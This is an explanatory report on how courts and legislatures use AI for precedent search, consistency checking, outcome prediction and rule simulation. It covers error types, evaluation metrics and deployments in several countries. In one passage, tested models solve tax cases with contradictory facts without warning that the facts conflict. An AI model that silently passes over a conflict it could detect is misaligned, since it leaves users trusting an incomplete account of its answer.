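# AI for Checking Legal Consistency and Predicting Legal Outcomes in Courts and Legislatures

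## What do these tools do, and what counts as an error?

Courts, parliaments and government ministries use artificial intelligence (AI) to search earlier decisions, compare legal texts, and estimate how a court will rule or what a new rule will cost. The software ranges from rules written by programmers to the language models behind chatbots. What counts as a mistake depends on the task and on whether the legal question has a single right answer.

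### Four tasks

The most familiar use of these tools is to find and summarise precedents, which are earlier court decisions that later courts must or may follow, depending on the country and the rank of the court. Suppose a judge must decide whether a landlord may keep a deposit because the tenant repainted the kitchen. The judge asks the tool for appeal decisions on redecoration, and it returns five cases with a one-paragraph summary of each.

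Consistency checking means looking for places where a legal text contradicts itself, other law in force, or a higher norm such as a constitution. For example, a fisheries bill might give boat owners 30 days to renew a licence in its fourth clause but 45 days in a schedule. A check of the bill alone would find this contradiction, but only a comparison with the rest of the statute book would find a conflict with an old harbour act that makes every licence expire in January. *LegalWiz* (2025), a system that generates deliberately contradictory documents for testing, also distinguishes contradictions within a text from those between texts. It attributes natural contradictions to causes including drafting slips, changing regulations and overlapping jurisdictions.

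Outcome prediction means estimating how a court will decide a case from information available before the decision. A lawyer for a sacked warehouse worker might enter the claim and the employer's reply, and get a 35% chance of winning, 25% of losing and 40% of a settlement. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that lawyers, insurers and the investors who fund lawsuits all work from such forecasts. People made them long before computers did, and in 1897 the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes defined law itself as a prediction of what courts will do.

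The last task is computing what a proposed rule would do. Suppose a member of parliament wants to add 20 euros a month to the allowance for a third child. A program applies the present rules and then the amended rules to the same sample of households, and subtracts one set of results from the other. This gives the cost to the budget and a list of who gains. Economists call this microsimulation, and the European Commission's *EUROMOD* does it for the tax and benefit systems of all EU member states.

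### Three kinds of system

The oldest approach is formalisation, which means rewriting a legal text as logical rules that a computer can execute. *XAI-LAW* (Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues, 2026) does this by hand for parts of the Italian Criminal Code. Its rule for snatch theft requires a theft in which the thief used force on the object but not on the person, since force on the person makes the crime robbery. Given the facts, the program works out which rules apply and can show the steps that led to its result. Formalisation is laborious because somebody has to write and maintain every rule. It also suits some areas of law better than others. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021), a programming language designed with lawyers, is intended for taxes, pensions and family benefits, where the terms are well defined and the text is already close to an algorithm.

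A classifier sorts an input into one of a fixed set of labels, using rules that it derives from past decisions with known outcomes rather than rules written by people. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), an overview whose first author is a Brazilian federal judge, calls this predictive AI and describes it as using historical data to inform decisions about the future. For example, Lera and colleagues built a system that reduces each document filed in a lawsuit to 98 features, such as the area of law, the types of party, the records of the judge and the law firms, and how the most similar earlier cases ended. A large set of decision trees then turns those features into probabilities of a win for the plaintiff, a loss, or a settlement, without giving a legal argument. The past results of similar cases were the strongest predictor.

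Large language models learn from enormous amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly, which lets them summarise, compare and draft in ordinary prose. A model working alone answers from patterns it learned in training, so many legal tools add retrieval, fetching documents from a database for the model to use in its answer. The model then has a real judgment to work from, though it may still misread the judgment.

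Developers also combine the approaches. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), which used GPT-4o and GPT-5 on American tax law, describes a system in which the language model drafts the formal rules and a logic engine searches them for inconsistencies. Dovier and colleagues preferred to write their rules by hand after ChatGPT failed to capture what Italian law means by an object's physical "adherence" to the victim's body. A team inside the French National Assembly uses plain rules instead of AI to calculate the effects of tax amendments in its simulator, because AI outputs can vary and members need reproducible results, according to *From Paris*, a newsletter article on the team's work.

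### Errors about precedent

A hallucination is AI output that states something false as fact, such as a case that does not exist. Invented cases get the most attention and are the easiest to catch, because a search of a complete database shows whether a case exists. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, examined American court filings and found four other kinds. The reference may belong to a different case from the one named beside it. The page number may be wrong. The quoted words may not appear in the judgment. Or the case may be real but not support the point. For example, a lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a requirement about proving the exact words of a defamation, but the decision does not discuss that subject.

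Retrieval does not remove this last kind of error. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) uses the term intrinsic hallucination for cases where a model is given the authentic document and still distorts or overgeneralises it. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) catalogues similar errors in systems that work from statutes, such as citing article 1300 of a civil code that has 1,260 articles, citing the right article but the wrong paragraph, or letting a local regulation override a superior statute.

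A citation can pass all the obvious checks and still mislead. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, give the example of someone who has lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. A federal rule does set 30 days for ordinary civil cases, so an answer that cites it points to a genuine rule on the right topic. But the next paragraph of the same rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. On their account, an authority supports a claim only if it:

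- exists,
- supports the proposition,
- applies in the legal setting at hand,
- is current on the relevant date, and
- has the status the tool gives it, so that a dissenting opinion, for instance, does not pass as binding law.

Under this standard, an argument that loses in court is not an error if it describes current law accurately and discloses the authority against it. It is an error to present a hoped-for extension of the law as settled. A tool also cannot avoid errors by refusing every question, because Taranukhin and Shwartz count withholding an answer that the law supports as a failure.

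### Missed contradictions and false alarms

A consistency checker can fail by not reporting a contradiction. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) tested six models on tax cases containing facts that could not all be true. The strongest models reported the conflict when asked to verify the input, but when asked to solve the same cases, they returned the answer to the uncorrupted version without warning. The conflict was in the facts, not the statute, but the result illustrates how software can miss a contradiction it is able to detect when it is doing a different task.

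False alarms are harder to define, because much legislation is deliberately written in a way that looks contradictory. Merigoux and colleagues use section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code as their running example. It lets people who sell their main home exclude the profit from their taxable income. A later paragraph caps the exclusion at $250,000, the next raises the cap to $500,000 for certain married couples, and another withdraws the exclusion from anyone who used it for a different sale within the past two years. A program that compared these sentences one by one would report several conflicts. A tax lawyer would recognise them as false alarms, because statutes routinely state the general rule first and the exceptions afterwards. Sometimes the general rule is unwritten. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) gives the example of a data-protection article that permits the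 processing of sensitive data only under certain conditions, from which lawyers infer a ban on processing it otherwise.

When two provisions really conflict, lawyers choose between them using three old maxims: the higher source of law prevails over the lower, the later over the earlier, and the specific over the general. But the maxims can also conflict with each other. *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (2012) describes a foreigner who applies to join the Italian army to obtain citizenship. The army rejects the application under the constitution, the higher law. The applicant replies that a 1992 statute is more specific because it deals with exactly this situation. A checker is right to flag these provisions for a lawyer to review, but it cannot settle the argument that determines whether they contradict each other.

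### Wrong forecasts and wrong calculations

A forecast is wrong if the side it favored loses. A tool can also be badly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence does not match its record. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) defines good calibration by whether outcomes given a 75% probability happen about 75% of the time. One failed forecast at 75% is therefore very weak evidence against a tool. But if only 75 of a hundred forecasts made at 99% were correct, the tool would be too overconfident to use in deciding whether to settle.

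Two faults in testing can make a predictor look better or worse than it is. The first is leakage, where a test case contains information that gives away the outcome the model is supposed to predict. This can easily happen when researchers use the facts as the court wrote them up in its judgment. Lera and colleagues guarded against it by removing the document that recorded the result and everything filed on or after that date. The second fault is labelling outcomes incorrectly. Recording who won, and how, takes some interpretation because, according to the labelling instructions in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), on British employment tribunals, a judgment may call a claim "dismissed" when the tribunal heard it in full and rejected it on the merits.

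Some errors in simulations of a proposed rule are programming bugs. Merigoux and colleagues report that nearly one million Americans received a wrong pandemic relief payment, or none, because the tax authority had implemented the rules incorrectly. When they formalised the French family benefits rules, they also found a bug in the official program. Other errors come from assumptions. EUROMOD does not model changes in people's behaviour, and it usually assumes that everyone claims the benefits they are entitled to and pays the tax they owe. If a larger child allowance led some parents to work fewer hours, the estimated cost could be wrong even if the code were correct.

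### Four measures

Suppose a tool predicts the outcomes of 100 past cases, of which claimants lost 70 and won 30. A baseline is the score of a trivial strategy, such as predicting "lost" every time, which would be right in 70 cases. For each outcome, recall is the share of cases with that outcome that the tool correctly identifies, and precision is the share of the tool's predictions of that outcome that are correct. F1 combines the two (twice their product, divided by their sum) and is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all outcomes, so the rare outcome counts as much as the common one.

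| | Always "lost" (baseline) | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that are correct | 70% | 75% |
| Precision for "won" | no such forecasts | 60% (15 of 25) |
| Recall for "won" | 0% (0 of 30) | 50% (15 of 30) |
| Precision for "lost" | 70% (70 of 100) | 80% (60 of 75) |
| Recall for "lost" | 100% (70 of 70) | 86% (60 of 70) |
| F1 for "won" / "lost" | 0% / 82% | 55% / 83% |
| Macro-F1 | 41% | 69% |

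The tool forecasts barely more outcomes correctly than a baseline that requires no knowledge of law. Macro-F1 shows the difference between them more clearly because the baseline never identifies a winning claim.

The same measures apply to finding errors, where a tool with high recall may still raise many false alarms. In tests that Liu and colleagues published in June 2026, GPT-5 with search tools caught 84.4% of the faulty citations but had an F1 of only 55.0%. That implies a precision of roughly 41%, so more than half of its alarms were false. Recall is also hard to measure because nobody knows how many contradictions a real statute book contains. Researchers usually plant errors and count how many the tool finds, but planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

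### When competent judges disagree

All of these scores are measured against an answer key, and in law the key is often just what one court happened to decide. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, collected the votes of judges at the European Court of Human Rights on 17,604 alleged violations and found that the judges were divided on about 7% of them. They attribute part of the disagreement to the human rights convention, which its drafters kept flexible so that judges could fit it to national circumstances. Recorded dissent probably understates how much outcomes depend on the judges, since it shows only whether the judges who sat together agreed. Copus and Hübert (2025), in *Measuring how much judges matter for case outcomes*, estimated that at least 38% of cases in the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, could have come out differently depending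 solely on which judges heard them.

A wrong forecast in such a case is an error about how those judges would decide, which is different from misreading the law. Accuracy therefore has a limit that better software may not raise, though nobody knows what that limit is. Lera and colleagues, for example, could not tell whether their hardest cases were legally open or depended on facts outside the court record. Dovier and colleagues built a program that returns a permissible outcome for each reading of a vague term and leaves the choice to the judge. On questions of precedent, Taranukhin and Shwartz provide the label "unsettled" for points on which reasonable authorities conflict or none controls.

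Conversely, a model can reach the legally right answer through invalid steps, and a score based on outcomes will miss this, as Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*. How much that matters depends on who is using the tool.

### Courts and legislatures as users

A court has to decide each case under the law as it stands. A judge who finds two provisions in conflict cannot wait for the legislature to redraft them, so the judge picks one, with the help of the maxims, and gives reasons. A losing party attacks those reasons on appeal. *Artificial Intelligence in Courts and Dispute Resolution* argues that people who cannot understand why a court convicted them cannot make real use of their right to have a higher court review the conviction. For an appeal, then, a correct forecast cannot replace reasons, and a correct verdict that rests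 on a misread precedent is defective. The article therefore favours letting the tool advise but requiring a human to make the decision.

Faced with the same two provisions, a legislature can change the law by repealing one or specifying which prevails. It may also leave both alone because the vague wording was needed to win a majority. Merigoux and colleagues observe that legal texts reflect past power struggles and compromises. A checker cannot tell these compromises from drafting mistakes.

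Human override, an official's power and practical ability to reject or change what a tool proposes, therefore differs between courts and legislatures. A judge can set the suggestion aside in each case and write reasons that stand without it. Legislators can amend the text or vote it down, usually before the rule has affected anyone. Accountability, the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences, also differs. A judge explains the decision in the judgment, and a higher court can reverse it for the parties concerned. Legislators answer mainly to voters, and a mistake they enact applies to everyone the law covers until they repeal it or, in countries that allow this, a court strikes it down. Ministries are between the two, because they can amend their own regulations, but courts in many countries can annul those regulations.

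## Where are courts using them?

Courts mostly use AI for legal research and to review long case files. Some also use it to draft rulings, and in China software compares judges' drafts with earlier judgments. It is hard to tell how common these uses are, since many judges adopt tools on their own and few have to disclose it. Most accounts of how well the tools work come from the courts that run them or the companies that sell them.

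### Research and reading in American courts

The best figures on individual judges come from the United States. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a survey in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 from 1,738 active federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. Of these, 112 (22.3%) replied. Just over 60% of respondents had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only about 22% did so daily or weekly.

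These percentages are rough. With 112 answers, chance alone could move the 60% figure by about nine points either way. A bigger problem is that nearly four in five judges did not reply, and those who did may be more interested in AI, or more worried about it. Only six appeals judges answered. Some answers also conflict. 51% of judges later ticked "I don't use AI in my work", although 15 of them had already reported using a listed tool. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that these judges made a mistake or used the tools too rarely to count, but three of the 15 had reported weekly use.

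Legal research was the most common task, at 30%, followed by document review, at 15.5%. About 38% of the judges had used the AI research features of Westlaw, a long-established legal database, compared with 29% for ChatGPT. Only two of the 110 judges used AI to draft documents for filing in a case, such as orders and opinions, two said they used it to make decisions, and five used it to inform decisions.

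Judges reported somewhat more AI use by their staff, but probably missed some of it, since several did not know what their clerks did. One judge described a clerk who finished a research memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write a memo on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases the tool cited were fake.

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, uses AI much more than most of the judges who answered it. *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) describes his routine. Before a hearing, he uploads the court filings and has AI produce a timeline of the case and a list of each side's claims. He may then ask it for questions to put to a lawyer, or for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. When a party requests summary judgment (a ruling without a trial), the evidence can fill volumes. In an age discrimination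 case, for example, he would upload all of it and ask for any statements that appear discriminatory. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has AI draft the ruling, but only after he has decided the case.

That order of work prevents the draft from influencing his decision. But the earlier steps could still influence it without his noticing, if a timeline leaves out an event or a list misses a discriminatory remark.

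State judges describe similar uses. Christopher Patterson, chief judge of a Florida circuit court, told Wu that his court asks a tool whether the law in the parties' filings is sound, and gets an answer with links to the authorities. He called this a test run, though it includes both active and old cases. *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (CalMatters, 2026) reports that roughly a dozen of the 51 California trial courts that had responded to CalMatters' records request said they used AI products from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft.

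Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, had to consider whether installing a ground-level trampoline counted as "landscaping". He asked ChatGPT and other models about the ordinary meaning of the term and described the exercise in a concurrence, a separate opinion that does not bind other courts. Ferrari and colleagues report that he concluded judges should be able to use language models alongside dictionaries when interpreting a text.

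### Draft rulings in California and Michigan

Learned Hand, a company that the former law clerk Shlomo Klapper started in 2024, sells courts an AI clerk that runs on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Los Angeles County Superior Court, one of the largest trial courts in the country, began testing it in February 2026 with six civil judges and their research attorneys. The contract costs about $314,000 and lasts into early 2027.

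The software takes in the parties' motions, which can run to hundreds of pages, and samples of the judge's own writing. It returns summaries, legal research and a draft of the tentative ruling. California judges often give the parties this provisional decision before a hearing so that the parties can argue against it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026), the court requires judges to review and edit a draft before they adopt it. Klapper says that a feature called Deep Verify checks every sentence against the cited sources and gives the judge links to them.

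It is unclear whether the drafts have affected real litigants. A court spokesperson told CalMatters that the testing covers only motions that judges have already decided, which would let staff compare each draft with the actual ruling without risk to the parties. But the contract also allows tests on live cases, and the rule about editing drafts before adopting them would serve no purpose if every motion had already been decided. The court would not say whether plaintiffs know that it is testing the tool on their cases.

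The contract also has a roadmap for family, probate and criminal cases, including criminal motions to suppress evidence and requests for relief after a conviction. The court says it will not move beyond civil work until its leadership is comfortable, and that it remains months or years from adopting such a tool permanently. It plans to evaluate the software every quarter against what it expects of a human law clerk, such as accurate research and sound analysis, but has not said how many errors it would accept.

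Riverside County, east of Los Angeles, is running a smaller test under a $10,000 agreement. Seven court attorneys who work on civil and probate cases have access to the tool, mainly to draft research memos for judges. The court says they do not use it for tentative rulings.

The Michigan Supreme Court appears to have gone further. It signed a contract in August 2025 and uses the software to review applications for permission to appeal, in both criminal and civil cases. Learned Hand (2025) announced that the court had first compared the software's output with its own work from past cases, but did not give the results. The company also says that trial courts in ten states use the software. As of May 2026 it had not published the results of its tests for accuracy and bias, so outsiders cannot check whether its safeguards against invented precedents work.

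### Grouping appeals and drafting in Brazil

Brazil had about 83.8 million active cases in 2023, and the average judge closes more than 2,000 a year. Many cases raise the same legal question, so one ruling can settle thousands of disputes if the court notices the repetition. Brazilian courts therefore built tools to sort appeals before they built tools to write decisions. Ferrari and colleagues describe six of the main systems.

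| Tool and court | Works from | Produces | Who acts on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICTOR, Supreme Court (2019) | Incoming appeals, converted from scans to text | A match with one of 28 recurring constitutional issues, or "inconclusive" | A civil servant makes the final classification |
| Athos, Superior Court of Justice | Appeals on non-constitutional law | Groups of appeals that raise similar questions | Court staff identify questions that a single precedent could settle |
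| ASSIS, Rio de Janeiro state court | The case file and existing case law | Summaries and draft decisions, at the judge's request | The judge reviews the draft |
| Chat-JT, labour courts | Labour case law from every level of court | Help with rulings that follow current precedent | The judge reviews the text |
| Logos, Superior Court of Justice (2025) | Cases, especially repetitive ones | Case assessments and draft rulings | The judge reviews the draft |
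| MARIA, Supreme Court (2024) | The justices' opinions | Draft summaries and headnotes | The justices edit and approve them |

VICTOR and Athos are classifiers or search tools, while the other four generate text. An error by Athos would usually put an appeal in the wrong group, which a lawyer can notice by reading the appeal. A drafting tool could misstate the facts or the law in a fluent paragraph, so checking its output takes more work. National rules from 2025 require human review of AI-generated text before it enters a decision.

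Athos has the clearest record of routine use. The Superior Court of Justice used it for 40% of the recurring legal questions the court formally recognised in 2020 and 2021. By mid-2021, more than 350,000 cases had ended in the lower courts without reaching the Superior Court, and the federal government's appeals had fallen by 11.2% in a year. Ferrari and colleagues credit Athos with contributing to this reduction. It may well have, but comparing one year with the previous one cannot separate the software's effect from other possible causes, such as the pandemic.

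In Brazil, too, judges use AI outside the official systems, with personal subscriptions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that they use to summarise files, transcribe hearings and compare witness statements. Ferrari, who helped write the 2025 rules, reports that courses on these tools filled up quickly.

### Similar-case search and warnings in China

Chinese courts use AI to make judges' decisions more alike. Early versions were local experiments. In 2019, The Diplomat (2019) reported that many courts were developing systems to send judges similar past cases, and that some had tried an "abnormal judgment warning" for decisions that differed greatly from earlier ones. The systems still vary by province, but the accounts of Ferrari and colleagues and the University of Cologne's *Algorithmic control and judicial conformity* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in China, suggest a process like this:

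1. The judge uploads the complaint or the record of a hearing, and the software retrieves comparable judgments from a national database.
2. Some systems also show how those cases ended, calculate an expected sentence or draft a judgment.
3. When the judge has a draft, the software compares it with past rulings and sometimes with administrative guidelines.
4. If the draft departs from them, the judge receives a warning. Some platforms propose a correction automatically.
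5. A judge who keeps the original decision has to justify it, in some settings in writing.

Guidance from the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, lists the circumstances in which courts must search for similar cases, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2020). The guidance took effect on July 31, 2020. Wang and Sun explain in *对最高人民法院《关于统一法律适用加强类案检索的指导意见（试行）》的解读*, a commentary for the law firm Han Kun, that a similar case must resemble the pending one in its basic facts, points of dispute and legal questions.

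Chinese judges who have to look for similar cases do not always have to follow them. Ferrari and colleagues overstate the law when they describe the Chinese system as making earlier cases binding. Wang and Sun read the 2020 guidance as meaning that only the "guiding cases" published by the Supreme People's Court are binding in practice, and that judges may treat all other similar cases as reference material. The Supreme People's Court Monitor blog post *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (2020) adds that the guidance does not turn China into a common-law country, where precedents are a source of law. According to the Supreme People's Court Monitor, judges must also search a newer official collection, the People's Court Case Database, but cannot use a case from it as the legal basis of a judgment.

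The warnings may make ordinary cases more binding in practice than they are in law. Ferrari and colleagues report that FaXin, a national legal AI model that the Supreme People's Court introduced in 2024, alerts a supervisor whenever a judge's decision differs from its recommendation. It also timestamps each action and links it to the judge's performance review. A judge who is free to depart from an earlier case may still follow it to avoid an inquiry. The parties see only the final judgment, so they cannot tell whether this happened. According to the University of Cologne, one provincial high court described the change as a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". The university also reports that internal court authorities, rather than the law, often define which cases count as similar.

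There seem to be no public figures on how many drafts set off a warning, how many judges then change their decision, or how many warnings are mistaken. Ferrari and colleagues' account of FaXin relies on other scholars' work, not their own observation. Actual use can be much narrower than the official description. Authorities in Shanghai built System 206 to check evidence and improve consistency in criminal cases, but studies found that courts used it mostly in simple, high-volume ones. The Blavatnik School of Government's *China*, part of an Oxford survey of AI in criminal justice, lists 13 tools in China, including a sentencing predictor, and describes training as neither mandatory nor systematic.

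Reports of Chinese "robot judges" need similar caution. A system in Hangzhou called Xiao Zhi summarises disputes, evaluates evidence and drafts documents, and according to some accounts it decides e-commerce and copyright disputes itself. In one publicised case, a court using it finished the whole hearing in under 30 minutes. Official policy does not support letting AI decide cases. Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026) reported that Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court, told the national legislature in March 2026 that AI must keep an "assistive" role.

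### Plans in England and Wales

The government has announced several tools for the courts of England and Wales, most of them still plans or pilots. In February 2026 the deputy prime minister, David Lammy, promised a pilot of AI for judges and legal advisers in magistrates' courts, which handle less serious crimes. Most magistrates are volunteers without legal qualifications who depend on those advisers to explain the law, so they would be poorly placed to catch an error in an adviser's research.

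Lammy also announced a trial of J-AI, an assistant for listing, which is deciding when and where the court will hear each case. Courts now do much of this locally with basic spreadsheets. According to Computer Weekly's *Deputy prime minister vows to reform justice system with AI*, J-AI processes case information to help judges spot and schedule cases that need action. Lammy promised a national roll-out as soon as possible if the pilot succeeds. The tool does not advise on the law, but a bad scheduling recommendation could make a defendant wait longer for trial.

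Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* (2026) reported that in June Lammy extended the plans to the Crown Court, which tries the most serious crimes. The court is due to get AI legal assistants, and judges their own AI tools, to help reduce a record backlog.

### An AI arbitrator

Arbitration comes closest to letting software decide a dispute. An arbitrator is a private judge whom the parties choose instead of a court, and courts normally enforce the arbitrator's decision, called an award. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers arbitrations, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction cases that the parties argue entirely on paper. Both sides must agree to use it. They submit their claims and evidence, and the system analyses the arguments and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator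 then reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the award.

The human formally makes the decision, as in the Los Angeles pilot. But the software proposes who should win before the human has ruled, whereas Rodriguez asks for a draft only after making up his mind. The quality of the human review also matters more than in a trial court, because American courts rarely overturn an arbitrator's award for a legal error alone. But the parties have a choice that litigants usually lack, since either can refuse the AI arbitrator. A builder and a subcontractor disputing a small invoice may reasonably prefer a quick, cheap answer to a more careful one.

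### Claims about time saved

Courts say they buy these tools mainly to save time, but they have published little evidence that the tools do so. Rodriguez says that a timeline that took a clerk 30 minutes to an hour now appears instantly. This is plausible for that step, but it leaves out the time needed to check the timeline against the filings. Patterson calls the preliminary results in Florida "very positive" without giving figures. The National Center for State Courts interviewed 13 American judges in late 2025 for *Judicial use of generative AI*, and they named efficiency as the top benefit. The interviewers chose them because they were early adopters, and nobody timed their work.

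The largest claim comes from China. According to The Decoder, Xu and colleagues wrote in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering that the country's court technology cut judges' average workload by more than a third and saved 1.7 billion working hours between 2019 and 2021. The two figures cannot both describe judges alone, because China has roughly 130,000 judges and a third of their working time over three years would be less than 300 million hours. Most of the claimed saving must therefore have gone to other people, perhaps litigants who filed documents online instead of travelling to court. If so, much of it came from ordinary digitisation, and we can learn little from it about AI that searches precedents or drafts judgments.

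Ferrari and colleagues also repeat a report that some systems can cut case processing time by more than half, but the source is a case study by IBM, which sells AI to courts. A convincing test would randomly assign similar cases to judges with and without the tool, and count the time spent checking and correcting its output. It would also compare errors in the finished rulings, since a court can save time by checking less.

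## Where are legislatures and ministries using them?

Parliaments and ministries mostly use AI to search, sort and summarise legal texts. Software that looks for contradictions in a draft is largely at the prototype stage. Few details are public about the most ambitious plans, which are for AI that writes law. The table gives the latest known status of the main projects.

| Project | Task | Status | Published accuracy |
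|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, Chamber of Deputies | Puts amendments into the required form | In use | None known |
| Italy, GENAI4LEX-B checker | Looks for clashes between a draft and existing law | Prototype | None known |
| Italy, Senate | Groups and explains amendments | In use, extent unclear | None known |
| Brazil, Ulysses | Sorts bills, amendments and public comments | In use | None known |
| New Zealand | Drafts explanatory notes | Finished trial | No error rate known |
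| UK government | Finds reporting and consultation duties | In use | "Very high", without a figure |
| European Commission | Would detect inconsistencies | Planned | Nothing to test yet |
| Virginia | Proposes cuts to regulations | Pilot launched in 2025 | None known |
| United Arab Emirates | Would draft and review laws | Announced | None known |
| Albania | Aligns national law with EU law | Partly in use, partly in development | None known |
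| France, National Assembly | Calculates the effects of tax and benefit changes | In use, without AI in the calculation | Validation note for a related model |

### Research before drafting

Before a ministry writes a bill, it often asks the public for comments and then has to read them. The UK government built a tool called Consult to help with this. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the government's figures from a review of the water industry, in which Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses into themes in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the result, or less than two seconds per response. They cannot have read every response in that time, and could easily have missed an objection that only a few people raised.

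In a January 2026 dossier from the Senato della Repubblica, Italy's upper house, the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, describes its own tools. One is a chatbot that answers deputies' questions about a bill. It uses only briefings by the Chamber's staff and written submissions from committee witnesses, and it links every statement to its source.

The links let readers check an answer quickly. The Chamber describes the material as "certified", but this applies only to its origin. An authentic submission from an industry group can still contain a doubtful claim about what the bill would cost.

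### Writing drafts and explanations

New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, tried five uses of AI in a six-month programme. One was writing explanatory notes, which are attached to bills and summarise what each clause would do. According to Apolitical, an online network for public servants, the trial covered only bills that amend an existing act. Ordinary software divided the documents into parts, and a language model wrote the summaries. The model did much better with small sections than with a whole bill.

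*NZ Parliamentary Counsel Office explores legislative drafting with AI*, by Catalyst, the company that built the prototype, reports that the models had between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than the leading models of 2026. The larger models the team tried generally wrote better drafts, but their mistakes were harder to catch. The team worried that drafters would trust them too much, so it let drafters compare several versions of a note. It also trained a small model further on 200 examples of New Zealand legislation.

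Catalyst claims that working clause by clause made the tool suitable for any type of legislation, but the trial covered only amendment bills, which is not enough to show this. The company also mentions "measurable improvements" without giving measurements. The Parliamentary Counsel Office published a report and the code but did not measure time savings. Its deputy chief executive for digital services, Andy Neale, has suggested that halving the time needed to write a note would count as success.

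Australia's federal drafting office, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, is also still experimenting with AI, according to its *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2026). Stokel-Walker reports that the US federal government plans to use Google's Gemini to draft supporting text for new regulations.

The United Arab Emirates has announced plans to use AI more widely, to help write new laws and review existing ones. IE University's *AI to draft legislation?* reports the country's estimate that this could speed up lawmaking by 70%. The estimate does not cover the quality of the laws. Rony Medaglia, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, thinks the country wants to turn AI into "some sort of co-legislator".

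### Checking a draft against other law

The University of Bologna leads GENAI4LEX-B, an attempt to build a consistency checker for a parliament. The Chamber of Deputies chose the project in 2024 as one of three from 28 proposals. The prototypes find the laws and rulings relevant to a draft, summarise committee amendments, and test whether the draft fits the law in force. A language model writes the summaries, while a separate reasoning engine called Houdini checks the draft against a formalised version of the legal rules and flags conflicts with existing law.

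Apolitical describes the project as a set of prototypes still in testing, with no measured effect on lawmaking, while the Senate's dossier reports that deputies already use the amendment tool that grew out of it. Both may be right, because the Chamber's description of that tool covers the form of amendments and the chatbot for background reading, but not Houdini's comparison with existing law. The deputies' use of the tool is therefore not evidence that they rely on automated consistency checks.

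Monica Palmirani, who leads the project, says the system crashed during testing and her team had to monitor the machine's performance. She also asks how government and parliament can keep their roles apart if both use the same tool. If the software misses a contradiction when a ministry checks its bill, it will probably miss the same contradiction when parliament checks the bill.

The European Commission is at an earlier stage. In March, *EU plans to use AI to improve laws* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported on a draft document that sets out plans for AI tools to help detect inconsistencies and excessive red tape in EU legislation. The Commission also wants AI to help member states write EU law into their national law. The tools would support human oversight without replacing it. The GENAI4LEX-B team hopes to try its prototypes with the Commission's informatics department. Estonia's prime minister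 has encouraged parliament to consider checking bills with AI.

Albania wants to join the EU and must first bring its law into line with the EU's. Prime Minister Edi Rama says the government is creating a model that will write EU rules into Albanian law and check that the two agree. According to IE University, the justice ministry already uses AI to identify and resolve overlaps between laws.

### Handling amendments

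Sorting amendments is a more established use. Members can propose so many changes to a bill that staff struggle to put them in order before the vote. Italy's Chamber of Deputies has had an AI system for this since the previous legislature, which ended in 2022. It does the basic ordering and identifies similar amendments.

The newer tool helps earlier, when deputies draft amendments. A deputy concentrates on the substance of a change, and the software puts it into the standard formulas the Chamber requires, with links to the official database of legislation in force. The deputy can then send the amendment electronically for signature and filing. Because amendments arrive in the right form, staff can check and compile them faster.

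The Italian Senate uses AI to help prepare an ordered file of amendments with comments, and to clarify what an amendment would change when its wording is obscure or refers only implicitly to other law. Stokel-Walker adds that the Senate's software groups similar proposals and flags possible filibustering, in which members file masses of amendments to delay a vote. Judging whether a party is obstructing a bill or seriously trying to improve it is political, so a false alarm could be unfair to a minority. Staff still compare the substance of the proposals.

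De Vrieze writes in *AI integration in lawmaking requires a parliamentary change process* that Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has perhaps the most comprehensive set of tools, known as Ulysses. The Chamber uses AI to analyse bills, group amendments and categorise citizens' comments. It is also introducing an internal chatbot, Ulysses Chat, and making it easier for staff to use Claude, Gemini and GPT. De Vrieze warns that many parliamentary pilots elsewhere remain isolated or depend on one enthusiastic person.

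In *Report on AI in Parliamentary Context*, Palmirani, Bresciani and colleagues (2024) point out that software for grouping texts by similarity can match "art. 3" with "art. 13" although the two articles have completely different content. Suppose one amendment to a housing bill deletes article 3, which limits rents, and another deletes article 13, which sets the date the law takes effect. The amendments differ by only one character, so the software might group them together. Palmirani and colleagues therefore want such systems to take account of the provisions a text cites.

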